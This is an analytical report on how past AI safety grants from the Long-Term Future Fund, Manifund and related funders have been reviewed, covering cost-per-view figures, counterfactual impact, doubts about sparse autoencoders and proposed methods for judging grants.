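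Sempere published only two of his individual verdicts. He rated Robert Miles's videos more successful than expected. The other verdict was on a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. He found it hard to evaluate without knowing Russian, so he wrote to the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it became financially independent and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week and 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though without the organiser's reply he might have listed its outcome as unknown.

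Other grants with unknown outcomes may have gone equally well. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of online information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to assess.

He also found that people with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better than the rest. He suggests that many people start a project for free, show they can do it and get paid later, though he notes this model has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work without pay.

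He kept the other verdicts private because some recipients would find them unfair or stressful. Publicly calling a grant a failure could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken verdict would do the most damage to the person it was about. He showed the full document to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful.

These are good reasons, but they mean readers can't check his judgements. Removing the names wouldn't have helped much, because anyone could match a $50,000 grant for a Moscow community centre to the public list. He could have asked all 23 recipients for permission, as he did with Kocherga's organiser, and published his verdicts on those who agreed, but these would probably have looked better than the full set.

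The 23 grants are less than 3% of all LTFF grants and received about 2% of the fund's money. Commenters told Sempere that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021. It later had different managers and far more applicants, so his 48% is a poor estimate for the grants of 2022 or 2025.

### What the LTFF reported about its own grants

When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* listed seven public recipients whose grants stood out to her as "great": Manifold Markets, the podcast AXRP, Robert Miles, the forecasting project Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, and SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. She doesn't say how she chose them or what each one achieved with the money. The list is mainly useful as a starting point for later reviewers looking for the fund's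 largest successes.

The fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024 gives more detail on results, but for very few grants. Zhang and colleagues highlight six grants on the fund's website, and only two of the write-ups have a section on outcomes. One of those two write-ups covers Joshua Clymer's $1,500 test of how models follow instructions. He and his co-authors found that training on easy tasks doesn't naturally carry over to hard ones, even when the model very probably knows the answer.

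The other outcome is more mixed. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid's $40,000 project on steering language models had produced two preprints by the time of the report, but Zhang thought neither had yet appeared at a conference or in a journal. Under Sempere's scheme, a reviewer might have judged that the project fell short of hopes, or that it was too soon to tell.

The remaining write-ups mostly describe what the recipients had done before. Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders. He reported no results yet from Alignment Ecosystem Development or the anonymous biosecurity researcher. The forum version by Zhang and colleagues adds a seventh grant, $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, which ran until June 2024, after the reporting period ended.

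The two grants with stated outcomes together cost $41,500, less than 1% of the $5.36 million the fund paid out in those eleven months. The fund warned that its highlights were probably unrepresentative even of its average grant. These two grants show what a small grant can produce, but readers can't use them to estimate how often small grants succeed.

The fund's closure in 2026 was a natural occasion for a full review, but *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* doesn't include one. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the launch post for the LTFF's successor, calls the LTFF "highly impactful" and says that many great organisations and people got their first money from it. That is good evidence that the LTFF found people early. It would also be evidence of impact if those people would otherwise have given up or started much later, but the post doesn't address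 whether they would have.

### Manifund's favourite grants and its doubtful ones

Manifund has reviewed its own grants twice. In 2025, a new employee picked three AI safety regrants he liked and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* describes these as low-confidence opinions.

Richardson's favourite grant was $143,200 from four regrantors in 2023 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues. They wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training, was worth pursuing as a way to make AI safer. The group founded Timaeus, published several papers and won $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland says the grant let them start months earlier and helped them raise money later. Richardson thought they would probably have found the other money anyway, and admitted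 he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

Richardson also liked the $37,000 given to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that two people had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. Its subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 after the first regrant, and it reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. His last favourite was $9,000 towards a 2024 survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. The survey came out, but it drew about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and nobody produced the polished version for policymakers that the larger budget was supposed to cover. Richardson says he would still have supported the grant if he had known this, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who paid for it, was less enthusiastic.

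The three doubtful grants were much larger:

| Recipient | Amount | Richardson's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a pilot of a new AI benchmark | $200,000 | The details were confidential, and the benchmark might speed up AI progress |
| Center for AI Safety, for a publication now called AI Frontiers | $250,000 | The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, ran the organisation |
| SaferAI, for general support | $100,000 | Its inexperienced leaders might be expanding too fast |

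These grants total $550,000, nearly three times what the regrantors had given to his three favourites. But he was mostly judging whether each grant made good use of regranting, and only partly what it had achieved. Austin Chen added a note to the post saying that some of these recipients deserved far more money, and that his concern was whether the regrants had moved money to projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. SaferAI had received its grant only in February 2025, and Adam Gleave, who made the grant, still supported it. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers had been running for only a couple of weeks. He suggested judging an older grant of his with similar features, $190,000 for a benchmark called WMDP.

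A year later, Manifund put WMDP on a list of its best grants. The grant paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. According to Manifund, WMDP became the standard benchmark for research on making models forget such knowledge. The list partly supports Hendrycks's objection, because a reviewer who looked at WMDP two weeks after its release couldn't have known it would be used this way.

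Neuronpedia, also on the list, received $2,500 in 2023 for what was then a game. Its creator later turned it into a tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of models, although the project would have failed if judged by its original plan.

Manifund chose the list with some help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ranked all of Manifund's regrants with hindsight. Claude's top five and its eighth choice made the final list. Manifund was raising money when it published the list, and says that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based. That could be true, but only if the successes are large enough to justify the spending on everything else, so the argument depends heavily on how Manifund measures them.

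### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund has tried to measure one of them. Timaeus eventually merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits a fifth of that to Timaeus and divides it by everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

return = (20% × $160 million) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

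At that rate, the regrantors' $143,200 was worth about $7.6 million by 2026, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had spent. The method treats a donation like a share in a start-up, whose value rises when later investors pay more. It assumes that all donations in a year form one funding round, and that the organisation sells the same fraction of its impact each year.

The 20% is also a guess, although Manifund calls it conservative. Manifund acknowledges that much of the credit for the $160 million may belong to Geoffrey Irving. Timaeus's share would have to be at least 14% for the regrant to cover the programme's costs. If it were 10%, the return would be about 27-fold, or $3.8 million.

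More fundamentally, the calculation treats raising money as equivalent to doing good. A large grant from Coefficient Giving is a useful sign, because its staff have more time to investigate than a regrantor does, but the grant still rests on a forecast made before Resolution has spent most of the money. If the research fails, the 53-fold return will have measured only how well the regrantors predicted another funder's decision.

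It is also not an estimate of counterfactual impact. Manifund's method credits the regrantors with roughly a quarter of everything Timaeus went on to achieve, based on their part of the 2023 money. If Richardson was right that Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere, the regrant brought its work forward by some months and made it more secure. Those months could be very valuable, but they are worth less than a quarter of everything Timaeus achieved.

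### The $100,000 video game

Outsiders have less reason than a fund to pick out its successes. Nicolae looked through EA Funds' database out of curiosity, and in June 2024 wrote about $100,000 that the LTFF had approved in July 2022 for a company called Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game. The game was to be about the stop button problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nicolae could find no mention of it outside EA Funds' website. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

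In the discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, the LTFF manager who had evaluated the grant said that it looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He added that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market pay. The person at EA Funds who had explained the progress reports believed the developer had worked the promised hours, which makes the case look more like an honest failure than a misuse of money. A public search couldn't have revealed the hours worked.

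Nicolae also reported finding numerous other cases, many of them worse, among digital creators, people changing careers and researchers who had published no papers. The post doesn't include their names, the number of cases or the number of grants Nicolae checked, so a reader can't tell what share of the grants failed.

Even a finished game might have been hard to assess. In the same discussion, two LTFF managers disagreed about a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The game attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and saw almost no traceable long-term effect. The other knew several people who said they had learned safety ideas from it, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

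### Evaluating the fund instead of its grants

Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023 to decide which funds to recommend. It judged them mainly on the quality of their decision-making. Townsend, who wrote the Longview report, says the team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and discussion. The researchers saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and some private information on all of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants.

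The report describes results for only one grant. Longview made it several years earlier and forecast how the grantee would do on certain measures. Giving What We Can checked the forecasts against public information and found that the grantee did as well as expected or better. This is a much stronger kind of evidence than a grantee's own report, because Longview wrote down its expectations before it knew the outcome. But it is a single case, and Longview supplied the documents.

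Townsend thought the LTFF's processes had more room for improvement than Longview's, but he didn't think this meant that Longview's grants were more cost-effective. He also noted that money given to the LTFF was more likely to reach projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, so it recommended both and split the money in its own fund equally between them. The "top-rated" label on both funds did not mean that anyone had compared their results.

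Townsend discloses the conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund and written its public reports. It was also part of Effective Ventures, which hosted the LTFF.

### How the reviews compare

| Review | Evaluator's tie to the funder | Sample | Main gap | Time since grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | Outsider, who set aside five grants over conflicts | 23 grants | Six unknown outcomes | At least two years | 11 met or beat expectations |
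| Zhang and colleagues | The fund's own managers | Six highlighted grants of 141 | Four without an outcomes section | About a year or less | A published benchmark and two preprints |
| Townsend | Giving What We Can had started the fund | Six past grants or investigations in some depth | Results checked for one | Several years, for that one | Grantee matched or beat forecasts |
| Nicolae | No stated tie | One named grant | Other cases not listed | Almost two years | No game found |
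| Richardson | Employee | Six hand-picked regrants | Judged fit more than results | From a few months to about two years | Three good fits, three poor ones |
| Manifund | The funder itself, while raising money | Six hand-picked successes | No failures included | Two to three years | One grant said to repay the whole programme |

The reviewers' conclusions mostly follow from how they chose their grants. Nicolae picked one disappointing grant from a public database, and Manifund wrote about successes while it was raising money. Only Sempere covered whole rounds, apart from the grants he set aside, and he found plenty of successes and plenty of disappointments. His result is therefore the best available, even though his searches were quick and his sample is the oldest.

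The other reviews give some support to his finding that people who have already done similar work are more likely to succeed. ChinaTalk existed before its regrant, Leech had written the previous year's survey, and Bloom had spent six months as an independent researcher. But Manifund picked these cases because they went well, and Lone Pine Games had also released a game before. A track record seems to improve the odds of success but is far from a guarantee.

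The reviews also suggest that two years is about the earliest time to judge an ambitious grant. Before then a reviewer can usually see whether the grantee finished a paper or launched a website, but not whether anyone uses it.

None of the reviewers followed the applicants a fund had turned down. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) explains that its grants programme turned down several AI alignment proposals because it couldn't fully evaluate them. If one of those applicants later did important work without the money, a review of the programme's grants would not show it. The reviews can help to find wasted grants, but they can't show how many good projects a fund missed or how much its grantees would have done without its money.

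### What a fuller review would cost

A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* thought the LTFF could reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluating its grants, but doubted that funders would want to pay that much. A basic review would cost far less. Spending two hours on each of 820 grants would take 1,640 hours, or 41 weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $164,000, which is less than half a percent of the $35 million the fund gave away.

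A random sample of 80 grants would take only about four weeks to review, and would estimate the share that met expectations to within about 11 percentage points. But it would be a poor way to find the most successful grants. If eight of the 820 grants were enormous successes, the sample would have a more than 40% chance of missing all of them. The reviewer should therefore also investigate the grants the managers consider their best, and could start with Bergal's seven.

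Grantees' progress reports already contain much of the information, and Sempere suggested using them to make such reviews cheaper. Another commenter proposed an automatic form on which grantees would see what they had promised in their application and report how much of it they had done. A person would check some of the answers at random. Grantees would still have a reason to overstate what they had done, but the form would at least cover people whose work never appeared online.

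TAIF has promised to include an impact assessment in its quarterly reports. A grant will rarely have results by the next quarter, so TAIF would learn more by reporting each quarter on grants made two years earlier. It won't have any grants that old until August 2028, but it could start with the LTFF's.

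## Why the success of a safety grant is hard to judge

A reviewer with every progress report the LTFF ever received would still struggle to say which grants succeeded, because the fund mainly wanted to make a catastrophe less likely. If a grant cut the risk from 10% to 9.999%, nobody could observe the difference or rerun history without the grant.

### What funders count instead

Funders therefore count things they hope correlate with lower risk, such as papers, views, hires and career changes. Applicants often suggest the measures. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) quotes the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, who sent participants questionnaires and tracked their career decisions, collaborations and publications. A developer of forecasting software planned to judge success by user activity and upvotes on LessWrong, at least at first.

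A camp whose participants all leave the field has probably failed. It is harder to tell whether a camp succeeded when 20 participants go on to work on AI safety, because they may have been going to do so anyway.

Video makers can report the most numbers because the platforms supply them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own YouTube channel, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. The collaboration clearly reached more people, but the figures don't show whether any of them did anything as a result.

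Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to improve on raw views. They estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel, then adjusted for quality:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random and higher for viewers with more influence. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys its message, and alignment measures how closely that message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Dividing by the channel's costs gives a figure per dollar, which was 150 to 300 for the good channels.

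The results depended heavily on the inputs. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI on TikTok, said the estimate of his viewing time was ten times too low and his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included the weeks Trazzi worked unpaid. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and Robert Miles's channel, the best known in the field, came near the bottom with 7.

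Jeff Kaufman questioned whether minutes of viewing time were the right unit. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video produces more viewing time (240 million minutes against 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would have preferred the long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. They disagree about how much a viewer gains from the second minute compared with the fiftieth, which more data can't settle.

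A rough measure can still be used to justify spending. Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators by saying that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. But as Abramovitch and Chen point out, a funder could also buy viewer-minutes by paying people to watch. At the world's average income of about $6 an hour, a dollar would buy ten minutes. Few funders would think that dollar did a twelfth as much good as one spent on videos people chose to watch, so viewer-minutes are a proxy for something else, presumably persuasion.

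### Robert Miles and the cost of a view

The LTFF gave Miles $39,000 in April 2019, when videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views. Sempere found that the nine videos he released over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. His own inputs give a slightly higher figure:

9 × 107,000 = 963,000 views

2 × $39,000 ÷ 963,000 = 8 cents per view

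The choice of what to count matters more than this small discrepancy. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. Sempere thought the LTFF deserved less credit for this reason, and said even something like 30 cents a view would be cheap. Adding the Patreon money raises the cost to only about 11 cents a view. It would reach 30 cents only if the LTFF got credit for about a quarter of the views.

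That could be fair. Sempere refers to the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the LTFF, the Patreon supporters and Miles were all indispensable, each would get a third of the credit.

| What the calculation includes | Cost per view |
|---|---|
| One LTFF grant | 4 cents |
| Two LTFF grants | 8 cents |
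| Two LTFF grants and two years of Patreon income | 11 cents |
| Two LTFF grants, with a third of the views credited to the LTFF | 24 cents |

None of these figures counts advertising income or what Miles could have earned elsewhere.

Later estimates disagree even about the total cost. In 2025 Abramovitch and Austin Chen assumed that Miles's work had cost $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, and had produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing. They found only about $300,000 in LTFF grants. Miles replied that he didn't think his funding could add up to $1 million, and that his channel's statistics showed 46 million minutes. Using $300,000 and 46 million minutes raises the estimate from 32 minutes per dollar to about 155. The lower cost leaves out work he did without pay, so the higher estimate probably overstates what the grants achieved per dollar.

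By 2023 or early 2024, the LTFF was giving Miles $121,575 for a year, about three times the 2019 grant. According to Zhang and colleagues, $71,000 was his stipend and about $50,000 was for contractors and other expenses. If the only video that year drew 200,000 views, the cost would be 61 cents a view. But that figure leaves out the podcast appearances, advice to researchers, online community and large question-and-answer website that the money also paid for. Zhang thought this other work was probably less valuable than the videos, while the grant's principal investigator still considered it much better than the fund's marginal grants.

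Sempere said that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. A little evidence on this comes from Abramovitch, who asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi replied that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber, so many people in the field would have discovered AI safety through him. Some of them might have discovered it another way a year later. Even so, these three reports are better evidence of the videos' effect than a count of three million views, and the LTFF could have looked for more by asking every applicant what first interested them in AI safety.

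### Whether the project would have happened anyway

A project's value and a grant's impact can be very different. A simple way to connect them is:

impact = value of the project × (chance it happens with the grant − chance it happens without it)

Suppose our researcher's work on detecting deception is worth $200,000, meaning a well-informed donor would pay up to that much for it. She will certainly do the work if the LTFF gives her $50,000, but she also has a 60% chance of getting the money elsewhere. The grant's impact is $200,000 × (1 − 0.6) = $80,000, which still justifies making it. If her chance of other funding were 80%, the impact would be only $40,000, less than the grant. A reviewer who later reads her excellent paper would see the same success in both cases.

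This calculation leaves out the other funder, which can spend its $50,000 on something else if the LTFF pays. If its next-best project is worth $100,000, a 60% chance of freeing that money adds $60,000, for a total of $140,000. A grant that replaces another funder's money is therefore wasted only if that funder has no other good project to support.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, though chance occasionally provides a clue. One biosecurity applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) found most of a year's money elsewhere while the fund was still deciding. If the fund had paid immediately, it would probably have counted the whole year's work as a result of its grant, and a reviewer would have had no reason to object.

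The organiser of Kocherga, the Moscow community centre, told Sempere that the LTFF's grant had kept it alive. Grantees have an incentive to say such things, but there is some independent support, since according to the fund's 2019 announcement another fund at EA Funds had already turned Kocherga down. By contrast, the same announcement explains that the LTFF made a second grant to Ought, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, partly to reduce its dependence on two funders. The LTFF had concluded in the previous round that Ought was held back more by hiring than by money. On that reasoning, the LTFF could claim little credit even if Ought went on to great success.

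### How opinion of sparse autoencoders changed

Experts can also disagree about whether the work was good. The LTFF supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham while they worked on sparse autoencoders. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to describe the language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

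Zhang praised this work, and a senior researcher replied that only Anthropic's version was worth building on. Neither could have known at the time how the method would turn out.

In July 2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* described sparse autoencoders as popular tools and cited Cunningham's 2023 paper for early evidence that their features were interpretable. This counts against the senior researcher's view, since other people did find the independent work useful. But a few months earlier, a Google DeepMind interpretability team had reported negative results on practical tasks and lowered the method's priority, according to the title of a post cited in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025).

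*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) posed a more serious challenge. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which the features, or the pattern of when each feature was active, were fixed at random values. The random versions scored almost as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a property from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on changing the model's behaviour by editing features (0.73 against 0.72).

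If random features can pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a method has found anything real. The trained features may still be meaningful, but researchers need better tests to show it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) proposes a repair for one type of sparse autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good performance doesn't guarantee that researchers would find the same features again.

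A reviewer could have judged the grants a major success in 2023 and a doubtful investment in 2026. In either year, the reviewer would also have had to decide how much credit the grants deserved, because Anthropic published work similar to the independent grantees' at around the same time. The field would probably have adopted the method even without the grants.

The grants may have helped the people they funded more than they advanced the method. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for example, lists Cunningham as a co-author of an Anthropic study of how a language model works internally. If the LTFF's money helped train people who now do good research with other methods, it may have been well spent even if sparse autoencoders turn out to be a dead end.

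Zhang and colleagues also say that recent advances, including some by the LTFF's own grantees, helped bring so much money into this kind of research that the fund raised its bar for it. Attracting money and talent looks like a success, but if the method disappoints, it will also have kept those researchers from working on something else.

### Grants that may do harm

Funders can't tell from most of the measures they use whether a grant helped or did harm. A paper on steering language models may gain hundreds of citations because it makes models safer, or because it makes them easier to sell. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for two well-known methods, training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to follow written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

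When LessWrong users asked for assurances in 2023, the LTFF's managers discussed how grants could backfire. A company might respond to safer models by taking more risks elsewhere. Other researchers might waste time on a promising theory. A safety measure might prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. That last case is especially hard for a reviewer to judge, because the grant would have done what it promised.

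One manager doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm. He also said the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well, though it was working on this. Zhang and colleagues caution that the managers who took part were probably more pessimistic than the fund's typical manager.

If grants are independent, a fund can be very likely to do good overall even when each grant has only a 60% chance of doing good. A fund that makes 100 such grants, each doing either one unit of good or one unit of harm, has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm. The manager used the same reasoning but gave two reasons it might fail. Many grants depend on the same beliefs about AI, and if one shared belief decides whether all 100 do good or harm, the fund's chance is still only 60%. A single disastrous grant could also outweigh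 all the others.

Another manager argued that funding promising safety research was still right on the whole, because without it AI capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety. This is a reasonable defence of the field, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular paper made things better or worse.

### One great success in 100 grants

The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few "home runs" to make up for them. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that readers who don't accept this might have a good reason not to donate.

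Suppose one grant in 100 is a great success. A sample of 23 grants, the number Sempere judged, would include at least one only 21% of the time:

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21

A reviewer would need a sample of about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing a great success. TAIF's seed grant of about $1 million would fund roughly 28 grants of the LTFF's average size, so even if TAIF chooses very well, there is about a three-in-four chance that none of them will be a great success.

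Critics can fairly object that this reasoning could excuse any record. If a good fund expects failures, a bad fund can defend its own failures the same way. The objection is correct over a small number of grants. Suppose a good fund has a great success with one grant in 100, and a bad fund with one in 500. If we start out thinking a fund is equally likely to be either, and see no great success in 23 grants, the chance that it's the good one falls only from 50% to 45%.

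But the excuse gets weaker as a fund makes more grants. After 300 grants with no great success, the chance that a fund is the good one is only 8%. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, so it should be able to name several great successes and show that its money made a difference to them.

Even 820 grants are too few for fine comparisons between funds. If one in 100 of a fund's grants is a great success, it would average about eight great successes, and a fund with half that success rate would average about four. The worse fund would still match or beat the better one about 15% of the time by luck alone. Donors would need other evidence to choose between them.

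### Forecasts recorded with the grant

A fund can learn from its ordinary grants by writing down what it expects of them. When the LTFF approves our researcher's $50,000, the principal investigator for her grant could record an 80% chance that she publishes a result within a year and a 15% chance that another group builds on it within two. If the investigator forecasts a 15% chance for each of 100 grants and about 15 of the forecasts come true, they are well calibrated. The fund can also check whether grants with higher forecasts did better, which would show whether its managers can tell stronger projects from weaker ones.

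Making forecasts for 250 grants a year, at five minutes each, would take about 21 hours. Longview Philanthropy has made such forecasts for some of its grants, but checked them only when a grantee wanted more money. The LTFF's scores can't be used as forecasts because the managers were mostly estimating whether a grant would clear the funding bar.

A grant manager can forecast accurately and still choose poor grants, for example by correctly predicting that 100 dull papers will appear on time. The forecasts also concern papers and users, so they have the same problems as those measures. They would still stop a fund from deciding afterwards that it had never expected much from the grants that failed.

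### Reviews of decisions

A reviewer can also judge a decision by what the manager knew at the time, without knowing how the grant turned out. For the $100,000 grant for Lone Pine Games' video game, that would include what the manager knew in July 2022 about the developer's earlier release and the state of the fund's finances. This method is less affected by luck, which can make a careful decision end badly or a careless one end well.

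Giving What We Can has done the most work of this kind. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it recommended the LTFF partly because of the quality of the fund's applicants. It doesn't approve every fund it reviews, and in *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) it decided against relying on a global health fund run by Founders Pledge, although impact is much easier to measure in that field.

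The weakness of this approach is that the reviewer has to know what good reasoning about AI risk looks like, and nobody has enough results to be sure. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page on TAIF says that donors to this kind of work generally do best to rely on specialised grantmakers, partly because impact is hard to measure. This is sensible advice for a donor with little time, but the difficulty of measuring impact also makes it hard to know which specialists to trust.

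Manifund publishes the reasoning behind its regrants, so outsiders could review its decisions more easily than those of most funders. A reviewer could give the explanations to several experts, with names and outcomes hidden, and check whether the grants the experts preferred had turned out better.

### Following rejected applicants

To measure what a fund's money adds, a reviewer needs to know what happens to similar people who don't get it. No small AI safety funder seems to have published such a comparison. Zhang's follow-up on an applicant who had worried him doesn't provide one, because another funder had paid for that project.

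The LTFF has the records for a much better study. A reviewer could compare applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 before the bar rose in November 2022 with applicants who got the same scores afterward. Suppose there were 60 in each group, and three years later 50% of the funded applicants but only 30% of the rejected ones were doing useful safety work. That 20-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so it would probably not be due to chance.

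This comparison could be misleading because FTX collapsed in the same month, so the rejected applicants may have had an unusually hard time finding money elsewhere. A lottery among applications near the funding bar, like the one the Swiss National Science Foundation used, would avoid this problem because both groups would face the same conditions. But funders would learn little from either method about the highest-scoring grants, which may include most of the great successes.

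### Independent panels

In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund announced that researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, would assess the quality of the work from three grants to independent researchers on the theory of AI safety. Sempere's published review doesn't mention any verdicts from MIRI. MIRI was also not fully independent of the grants, because one of its researchers had recommended funding one of them.

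Lightcone Commons comes closer, although it was built to make grants, not to review them. If the platform keeps each evaluator's ranking, someone could compare the rankings with results in a few years to see whose judgement was best. This would fit Caleb Parikh's view that the LTFF's record belongs to particular people. The comparison would be fairest if evaluators couldn't see one another's rankings before submitting their own. It would still mainly cover projects that received money.

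A panel set up only for review could read work by funded and rejected applicants together, without knowing who had been funded. It should include both sceptics of the research area and people who work in it, and should publish their disagreements instead of averaging their judgments. If three experts each spent two hours on each of 40 pieces of work, the review would take 240 hours and cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. For research like the sparse autoencoder papers, the fund would need to pay for a second review several years later.
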